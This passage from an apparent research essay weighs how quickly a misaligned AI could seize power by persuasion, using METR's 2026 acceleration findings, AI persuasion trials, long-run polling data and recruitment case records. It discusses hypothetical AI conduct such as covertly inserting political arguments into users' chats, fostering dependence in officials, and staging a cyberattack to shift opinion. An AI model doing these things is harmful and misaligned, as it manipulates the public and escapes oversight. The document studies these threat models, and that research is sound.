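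### Inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an eleven-week examination of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR reviewed internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

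Anthropic's version of the capability index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic had been reporting smaller speed-ups. In September it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes newer unreleased models, so the difference from 1.5 doesn't mean that research sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

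Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its stock market listing documents, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

The estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion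 and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect. Users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. If experiments and training runs still took the same amount of time, the company would speed up by far less than 12 times, even if the polls were right.

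A twofold speed-up is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result, because AI can double the speed of research and the speed can then level off if each further improvement produces a smaller one. METR's evidence makes runaway acceleration more plausible, but only the size of the next few speed-ups will show whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

### Fast and slow forecasters

The AI Futures Project changed its dates only slightly in August 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them years earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They translated METR's findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by then.

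They then discarded every run of their model that didn't match the 1.7 figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model had put the probability of what actually happened at less than 4 percent, so its structure may well be wrong, and discarding the runs that didn't match doesn't correct that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

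*Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected a gradual takeoff, now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others warned that the world wasn't ready for an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026) gives their main concern in its headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The outlet Exame reported that the researchers' paper included tentative extrapolations in which AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

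The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gets much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2100. Assuming it exists by then, the median date was 2050.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Date of forecast |
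|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 | November 2026 |
| thezvi | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 | November 2026 |
| METR, eight-parameter model | 99 percent of AI research automated | About 2032 | February 2026 |
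| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

Some of this gap comes from definitions. An AI that can take over research at one company might still be a poor lawyer, so the forecast in the first row could come true in 2027 without proving the experts wrong. The institute sets a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone is close to that standard, and the two groups' forecasts still differ by about twenty years there, so definitions don't explain most of that difference.

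The panel also answered before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect earlier dates, though AI looks strongest on benchmarks.

Sceptics' arguments are better than the survey's. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain would require much more money and computing power. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes similar work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, which METR's findings now contradict.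 Those findings don't refute his argument about rising costs, because a company can speed up for a year by making the easiest improvements first.

In the same article, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving major problems in about three years. He thinks much of the work is trying many fairly obvious ideas with great persistence. If he is right, AI may not need much research taste to speed up the research a great deal.

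### Three windows

The period that matters for comparing the routes starts when AI can do nearly all AI research and ends when it far exceeds people at almost everything. Forecasters often give only the start date, and a forecaster who expects the period to start in 2045 may still expect it to be short.

Bostrom took seriously the possibility of a takeoff within weeks, and the fastest version of *AI 2027* comes close to that. Few recent forecasts treat it as the main case. Ord's argument counts against it, since companies would have to train and test new models in days.

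Some forecasts have AI capability rising over about one to three years. Tom Davidson's estimate for Open Philanthropy was three years. In his newer toy model, AI reaches superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's original scenario is shorter, at nine months.

The rise in AI capability is likely to take **a decade or more** if returns to research stay below one or if AI's performance on real work keeps lagging behind its benchmark results. Naam, Garicano and Imas make the main arguments for a rise this slow, though none of them says how long it would take. The expert panel's median forecast also implies that progress from today's AI will take a long time, but the final stage could still be fast.

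Slow progress can also speed up suddenly. Companies might spend ten years making steady progress with feedback loops slightly too weak to accelerate it, then find a training method that makes the loops strong enough. Governments would have been handing work to AI throughout those ten years, and would have perhaps a few months to take it back.

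## Experiments on how quickly minds change and how long the change lasts

However fast AI capabilities grow, an AI trying to seize power by persuasion still has to change people's minds. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins over Washington in about four months, but that figure is a guess. Persuasion trials measure something smaller, usually the effect of a single conversation with an AI.

### How a persuasion trial works

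Most of these trials follow the same steps. Participants read a statement, such as a proposed government policy, and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. They chat with an AI instructed to argue for the statement, then rate their agreement again. A control group, chosen at random, chats with an AI about something unrelated. If the first group's average rises from 45 to 60 and the control group's rises from 45 to 47, the persuasive effect is 13 points.

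The control group matters because people sometimes change their answers for no reason, though usually not by much. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of spoken conversations with 616 people on one polarising topic, the control group's first and second ratings correlated at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Opinions in the other groups moved even when the AI was not instructed to persuade anyone.

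To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers contact the same people later and ask for another rating. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes long-term follow-ups as rare.

An average effect of 13 points could mean that every participant moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of them moved by 52 and the rest did not move. The difference would matter a lot to an AI looking for a few devoted followers.

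### Fourteen minutes against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who had strong incentives to win. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or a machine. Three concerned British policy questions, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

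The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but they still lost to the AI. Forty-three of them then returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching improved their results by one point, which could easily be chance.

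| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The coached debaters' gap comes from a comparison within one experiment, so the rows don't all add up to the same score for AI.)

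The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

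Reading takes up roughly eight of the 14 minutes. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words, and this estimate assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute. Participants spend much of the remaining time typing. An AI that ran a thousand times faster would save almost no time, because the person's reading and typing set the pace.

A more capable AI might instead move people further in the same 14 minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and estimated that training with ten times more computing power adds about 1.6 points to the effect. Changes in later training mattered more. For example, two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than one point. When everything was set to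 maximize persuasion, the estimated effect averaged 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

That is a large effect for one conversation, but it doesn't look like mind control. The extrapolation could fail for an AI far more capable than those models, which might discover a technique nobody has tried. But the most effective technique found so far is to give people a lot of information quickly.

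### From opinions to money

Besides measuring opinions on a slider, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people would give away money. In their fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted for a median of ten minutes with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

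About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Their single conversation with the AI or a canvasser no longer had a detectable effect on whether they donated.

A change in people's opinions also doesn't reliably predict how many of them will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but, in one of the paper's studies, the least effective way to change behaviour. An AI that needs supporters to sign, march or disobey orders may therefore need a different approach from one that only needs them to agree.

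### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their three opinion experiments, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten). 2,782 people answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

So about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained. This estimate is rough, because the true remainder could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers also preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. But it's the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far, and it contradicts the idea that people were only humouring the researchers, since they would be unlikely to keep that up for months.

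Shorter follow-ups usually look much better for the persuader.

| Trial | What the conversation changed | Time until follow-up | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) | Willingness to admit one might be wrong | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | No detectable loss |
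| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | 1 month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | No detectable loss |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14 percent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, humans | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 5 percent, possibly none |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | Giving to charity | 4.5 months | None detectable |

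The simplest model of fading is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same fraction of what remains every month. It can't fit both of the results on political opinions. If 39 percent of a 12.9-point effect remained after one month and it kept fading at that rate, about a thousandth of a point would remain after ten months, but the researchers found 1.9 points. A steady decay that left 14 percent after ten months would leave 82 percent after one month, about twice what the 2025 experiments found. The effect would halve every three weeks at the rate calculated from the one-month result, compared with every three and a half months at the ten-month rate.

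Perhaps most of the effect fades quickly and a small part stays. Both figures would fit if a seventh of the effect were permanent and the rest shrank to 29 percent of its original size in the first month. But many other curves would also fit two points, and these two come from different studies, with different models, prompts and participants. Neither study measured the same people at both times. The mismatch could partly reflect newer models whose effects last longer.

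The conspiracy trials are an exception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first trial, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers recontacted participants from the first trial after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant recovery in belief.

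The exact point estimates above need some caution because they predate a correction to the data. *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, which, according to the publisher's summary, says the team hadn't screened participants quite as the article described. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers reanalysed the data and stand by their findings. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data for 748 people in the first trial and 1,346 in the second. Their summary still gives a fall of about 20 percent that lasts two months.

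One possible reason that conspiracy beliefs stay changed while policy opinions drift back is that the AI was pushing people towards what newspapers, teachers and most of their friends already said. Someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing will rarely meet a good argument for taking it up again, whereas someone with an opinion on taxes regularly hears from both sides. If that is right, an AI could keep people persuaded with little further effort when its message matches what they hear elsewhere. For example, an AI that persuades people to trust AI could more easily maintain that trust if everyone around them already shares it.

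Human persuasion can last for months too. In a 2016 field experiment in Florida, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers asked voters to think about times when others had judged them. In the 2025 experiments, AI models told to use this technique, called deep canvassing, persuaded people less than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But that comparison covers only immediate effects, and the method that persuades people most at first may not have the most lasting effect.

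Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, claim that their chatbot's effect grew over two weeks. Of their 53 participants, mostly in their early twenties, 47 returned for the follow-up. The chatbot tried to make people judge some immoral acts less harshly, and their average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The second drop wasn't statistically significant, and ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot also fell by 0.17 over the same two weeks, so the apparent growth is no larger than ordinary drift. The trial suggests that the initial change lasted two weeks, though in a small group.

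### Ten million conversations in a day

Suppose an AI runs 100,000 copies of itself, and 10 million people are willing to talk. Each copy has to hold 100 conversations, which takes about 23 hours at 14 minutes each. A campaign with 10,000 full-time human canvassers would need nearly six weeks to hold the same number of conversations.

With 10 million copies, the AI could finish in 14 minutes, but no faster. All 10 million people would also have to be awake and give it their attention for those 14 minutes, which adds up to about 2.3 million hours.

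A well-funded campaign could afford to pay people for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and at that rate 10 million conversations would cost £28 million. But a sudden offer to pay 10 million people to discuss politics would be hard to keep secret, and people who accept may differ from people who refuse. In both papers, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold such long and demanding conversations outside a paid survey.

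A misaligned AI that people already use could reach them much more easily because it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and the AI could slip its arguments into conversations that users had started for other reasons. But it would have less time for each argument than the AI in a trial, and anyone comparing many conversations might notice the pattern.

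If the ten-month result applied to these 10 million people, an average shift of 12.9 points on the day would shrink to 1.9 by the following summer. That fading would hardly matter if the AI needed only to win a referendum the next morning, rather than keep people's loyalty. If the winning side then signed away powers that nobody could take back, voters might return to their old opinions without being able to undo the result. Persuasion could therefore take very little time to execute, even though its effect on individual opinions fades, if one vote can settle the matter. Most constitutions make that difficult, and a 13-point average shift on a policy question doesn't translate directly into votes.

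### Talking to the same people again

An AI that needs lasting support could talk to people repeatedly. If each monthly conversation added 12.9 points and 39 percent of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the effect would level off at about 21 points just after each conversation and 8 points just before the next. With weekly conversations, the same gain and rate of decay would give more than 60 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts above 40 on a 100-point scale. The gains must therefore shrink at some point, though nobody knows how soon. The AI might run out of new arguments, or it might have already won over the people who were easiest to persuade.

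Multi-week trials are only beginning to show how quickly AI changes minds and how long the change lasts. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, who each discussed one topic with the same AI once a week for four weeks. After every session, participants reported how much it had changed their opinion. All 770 talked to an AI about their topic, so it is hard to separate the AI's influence from anything else that happened that month. People are also not very good at judging how much their own opinions have changed.

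The dropout rate may be more informative. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered, or 31 percent, completed all four sessions, even though they were survey panel members who had signed up to talk to an AI. An AI that needed four long conversations with each supporter would lose many people, unless it was more useful or better company than this chatbot, which was instructed never to let anyone change the subject.

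Repeated contact with an AI may also affect how well people judge claims on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether claims were true, with and without an AI's help, over four weeks. The AI kept correcting their mistakes, and its influence may have grown. But when participants judged new claims alone after using it, their accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points from each session to the next, compared with under 4 for judgements they made before using it. The researchers suspect short-term dependence or fatigue.

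If it was dependence, persuasion could last without anyone remembering an argument. A minister who has stopped checking claims without the AI doesn't need to hold its opinions for ten months, because the AI can supply them again for each decision. This would resemble the gradual loss of control in the slow scenarios much more than a mass conversion, but a four-week experiment about misinformation is weak evidence for it.

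### Paid volunteers, single issues and absent opponents

Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part, and most did so for money. People who would refuse to discuss politics with a stranger online may be harder to persuade, or the AI may never reach them. Well-informed people may also be slightly harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

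The trials also change one opinion at a time, usually on a question that is central to few people's lives. In the 2024 conspiracy trials, belief fell by only about 6 points among people for whom the theory mattered most. Belief in conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't discussed fell by 3 points. (Both figures predate the correction.) A seizure of power by persuasion would require people to accept a whole series of decisions, some of them plainly against their own interests, and no trial has come close to testing that.

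The chat also includes nobody who argues for the other side. Over the following ten months, participants hear opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and politicians, so some of the fading may be due to those arguments rather than to forgetting. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard version of GPT-4o could talk people into conspiracy theories, but that a second conversation correcting the claims reversed the new beliefs.

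Defenders could use AI this way quite quickly. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes trials that began within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and soon after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, while investigators still knew little about either. But defenders would have to find out what the attacking AI had told people, and then persuade the same people to spend another quarter of an hour talking to an AI. Defenders would also need an AI they could trust.

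The biggest difference between these trials and Agent-5's case is the relationship between the persuader and the person. Participants met their persuader as a stranger, once or a few times, and could forget about it afterwards, whereas Agent-5 is a daily adviser to the people it wins over. Trust built over weeks may matter more than any argument. It could make a small group of powerful people much easier to win over than these trials suggest, though they could be much harder to win over if they have staff whose job is to be suspicious.

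## Surveys that track public opinion over years

The longest follow-up in a study of AI persuasion covers ten months. Pollsters have asked Americans some questions in the same words since the 1970s, so their records can show changes too slow for an experiment to detect. Those changes reflect everything that influenced opinion over the period, from court rulings to family arguments, and almost none of it involved AI. The records therefore show how fast public opinion normally changes, and an AI that needed mass support within months would have to change it much faster.

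### Same-sex marriage and abortion

Few American opinions have changed as much as opinion on same-sex marriage. Support rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, an average of 1.7 points a year, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) gives some of the readings in between.

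| Period | Support for same-sex marriage | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 27 to 42 percent | +1.9 |
| 2004–2016 | 42 to 61 percent | +1.6 |
| 2016–2022 | 61 to 71 percent | +1.7 |
| 2023–2026 | 71 to 65 percent | −2.0 |

Support rose at a surprisingly even pace, from a quarter of the public to a majority in 15 years. The recent fall is mostly among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026, or 4.5 points a year. Some of that drop may come from supporters who no longer call themselves Republicans.

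A poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, so two such polls must differ by about six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If an AI moved opinion as fast as the same-sex marriage debate did, it could take more than three years for two polls to reliably show the shift. Pollsters who pooled many surveys would notice sooner.

By contrast, the share of Americans who call themselves "pro-choice" showed no net change after thirty years of campaigns by both sides of the abortion debate. Gallup (2026) found that it was 53 percent in both July 1996 and May 2026, though it had dropped as low as 41 percent in between.

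The wording of a poll question can change the results more than decades of debate do. In July 1996, 38 percent of respondents told Gallup that abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances. Pew Research Center's *Views on abortion, 1995-2026* (2026) gives 57 percent for that year, from polls with different answer options. Gallup let people choose "legal only in a few circumstances", which probably explains much of the gap.

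Public opinion on most issues changes little, as it has on abortion, and large shifts like the one on same-sex marriage are uncommon. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) summarizes research that the two later published as the book *The Rational Public*. They examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once since 1935. On 58 percent of these questions, opinion never changed by as much as six percentage points. They found 556 significant changes on the other questions, of which 44 percent were smaller than ten points and only 13 percent were as large as 20 or 30 points. These largest changes usually took many years.

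When American opinion followed a steady trend in those decades, it moved between one and two points a year on average. So opinion on same-sex marriage changed at a fairly ordinary speed, but it was unusual in moving in the same direction for 26 years.

### Changing minds and changing generations

National opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because young adults replace people who die. Researchers call this cohort replacement. Suppose 1.5 percent of adults die each year and the same number of people turn 18. If 70 percent of the newcomers support a policy that 30 percent of the dead supported, national support rises by 0.6 points a year. Even if every newcomer supported the policy and none of the dead had, support would rise by only 1.5 points a year. Support for same-sex marriage rose faster than that, which suggests that many people did change their minds.

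However persuasive an AI is, children it influenced before their opinions settled would need decades to become a majority. At the moment, the replacement of older generations by younger ones would also work against it. In an October 2026 poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65 percent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over.

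Unlike ordinary polls, which ask different people each time, panel surveys can separate the two kinds of change because they return to the same people. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined whether people who changed their answer kept the new one. It used a large American panel survey, conducted between 2006 and 2014, that interviewed each person three times over four years.

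For example, 2,259 people said in three interviews whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first two interviews, 257 changed their answer. If these changes were only slips or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

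For most of the 183 opinions and habits in the study, fewer than 1 percent of people changed lastingly within two years, and the share never exceeded 5 percent. Views on gay rights were an exception, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing sides. Views on legalizing marijuana also changed a lot, but mainly because younger generations replaced older ones.

Changes in political party membership and in habits such as churchgoing were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes, perhaps because other people help to sustain the new behavior. An AI might therefore keep people's support longer by getting them to join a group than by winning an argument.

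In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same interviews with a different method. In 71 percent of 536 cases, the answers fitted a model in which people drift away from a settled view and then return to it. A model with lasting change fitted better in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. The return to a settled view resembles the result of the trials in which most of the effect of a conversation with an AI had faded by the following year. Vaisey and Kiley suspect that lasting change mostly follows major public events.

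Other researchers think this understates how much adults change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to much longer panels, in which attitudes changed after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions and other items in five countries and concludes that individual change is common but generally small. That seems the best summary of the dispute, and changes that small would not be enough for an AI that needed to convert a country quickly. But all the interviews in Kiley and Vaisey's two papers took place before anyone talked to a chatbot every day. Their 2020 method also misses any shock that pushes everybody in the same direction.

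### Jumps within days

A shock can shift public opinion within weeks. Just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, 51 percent of Americans approved of President George W. Bush's job performance. By 22 September, 90 percent did. At the rate it rose, support for same-sex marriage would have taken about 23 years to gain the same 39 points. A year after the attacks, about two-thirds of Americans still approved of Bush, so roughly 40 percent of the jump remained. After two years his approval was back at around 50 percent, even though the invasion of Iraq had raised it again.

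Support for Black Lives Matter rose quickly after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Among registered voters, the lead of the movement's supporters over its opponents grew from 17 percentage points to 28 within about two weeks, according to the polling firm Civiqs. In separate surveys of all adults, support fell from 67 percent in June to 55 percent in September.

Even opinion on abortion has jumped once. In May 2022, someone leaked a draft of *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. That month, 53 percent of Americans told Gallup that abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances, up from 45 percent a year earlier. Hogenboom-Jones (2026), in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, argues that the shift has held steady. That is roughly true of the share who call themselves pro-choice, but support for broad legality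 had fallen to 48 percent by May 2026, losing five of the eight points it had gained. The leak may not explain the whole jump, because this support had already risen by seven points between 2019 and 2021.

### Could an AI manufacture an event?

The AI in the persuasion trials needed about 14 minutes of each person's attention. News of an attack can reach most of a country in an evening, and people hear it from sources they already trust.

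Page and Shapiro traced nearly all the significant changes they found to gradual social change, major events or new information in the media. On questions that pollsters repeated within weeks or months, the content of television news explained most of the change in opinion. But people react to events as the media report them, and the reports can be false. Page and Shapiro include the Gulf of Tonkin incident in their list of official deceptions. In August 1964 the American government reported two attacks on its ships off Vietnam, and the second almost certainly never happened. Three days after the second report, Congress authorized the use of force, with only two senators voting against. The authorization stayed in force until Congress repealed it in January 1971, far longer than a jump in the polls usually lasts.

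An AI could try something similar by staging a cyberattack and blaming a rival, or by provoking a real war, as U3 does in Clymer's story. It could also work through experts and commentators. Page and Shapiro link their statements in the news to large changes in opinion.

The result would be hard to control, though. After the *Dobbs* leak, opinion shifted away from the position the court was about to take. The September 2001 attacks strengthened the sitting president, an effect that would help an AI advising him but hurt one trying to replace him. In 1964, the government controlled most of the evidence about what had happened at sea. An AI without such control would depend on parliament acting before journalists and intelligence agencies uncovered the deception.

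### Opinion on AI in 2026

Opinion about AI is a current example, since in 2026 incidents with AI agents were heavily reported and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up from 60 percent in December 2025. That is about seven points a year, roughly four times the rate for same-sex marriage. But six points is close to the smallest difference between two ordinary polls that is distinguishable from chance, and a rate measured over ten months may not last.

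The importance people gave to AI changed much faster. In December 2025, 7 percent put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The figure was 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October.

General views of AI seem to have changed less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The incidents may mainly have made people care more about a view they already held.

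In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of big technology companies runs across party lines. Question wording also matters here. In the poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. When Quinnipiac gave people a list of options, 77 percent chose either slowing down or stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. That 13-point gap is twice the year's change on regulation.

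An AI that needed the public's open consent would start at a disadvantage, but it might not need consent if people kept using it anyway. In the Pulse of NH article, 57 percent call AI bad for society, but 50 percent say it is good for them personally. In Navigator Research's figures, people who use AI often are more hopeful than anxious about it, by 40 to 26 percent, while those who rarely or never use it are more anxious than hopeful, by 58 to 11 percent. Hopeful people may use AI more, but if using it makes people hopeful, opinion could soften as more people come to depend on it.

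None of these polls can show what caused the changes. The incidents, the midterm election campaign, local fights over data centres and the warnings from company leaders all came within a few months of each other. If an AI had also been nudging millions of users in one direction, the polls could not separate its influence from that of the other events.

### From opinions to decisions

Support for same-sex marriage first reached a majority in 2011, and the Supreme Court, which has nine judges, made it a national right in 2015. The court later moved the law against the trend in opinion when it ended the national right to abortion. By 2026, 13 states had banned abortion with few exceptions, although the public supported legal abortion more than it had before the ruling.

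Public opinion and policy also differ on AI regulation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. President Trump opposed a slowdown and announced that technology leaders had signed a document to police themselves. The gap may be partly because voters care more about other issues. Even after AI rose as an issue in October, three times as many people put inflation among their top five issues as put AI there.

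People also give up nothing by answering a pollster, and where they are afraid to answer honestly, a poll can miss opposition that later surfaces all at once. A poll can also miss a quiet takeover. A sample of 1,001 adults will almost certainly include no cabinet ministers, so the published figures would not change if Agent-5 had won over the entire cabinet.

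## Case records of recruitment from first contact to commitment

Some plans need far fewer people than a cabinet. A technician who opens a network, a chemist who orders materials and a banker who moves the money might be enough. None of the persuasion trials involved a commitment of this kind. Terrorist movements, sects, spy agencies and fraud gangs do seek such commitments, and case records of their recruiting give some idea of how long people take to agree.

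### How long extremists take to act

Klausen (2016), in *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories of American “Homegrown” Al Qaeda-Inspired Terrorist Offenders*, traced 135 Americans who turned to jihadist terrorism while living in the United States. Her team read court files, online posts and interviews with relatives, and noted when each person first showed any of 24 kinds of behaviour, such as seeking out a new religious authority. The team timed each case from the first sign of interest in jihadist ideas until the person left to join a group abroad, died in a terrorist act or went to jail.

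The median was 50 months. The fastest quarter typically took one to two years. The slowest quarter took more than seven years, and some people spent a decade looking for a group that would accept them.

In *Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories*, Jayasumana and Klausen (2021) found a median of 24 months in a larger sample of 299 American and British jihadists. They also write that most people act in less than a year, which contradicts that median. More dangerous commitments didn't always take longer. The median was under 15 months for people who only went abroad to fight and 34 months for people who only did nonviolent work such as fundraising, perhaps because police take longer to catch a fundraiser. It was longest, at almost 40 months, for people who both went abroad to join a group and turned to violence at home, often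 in that order.

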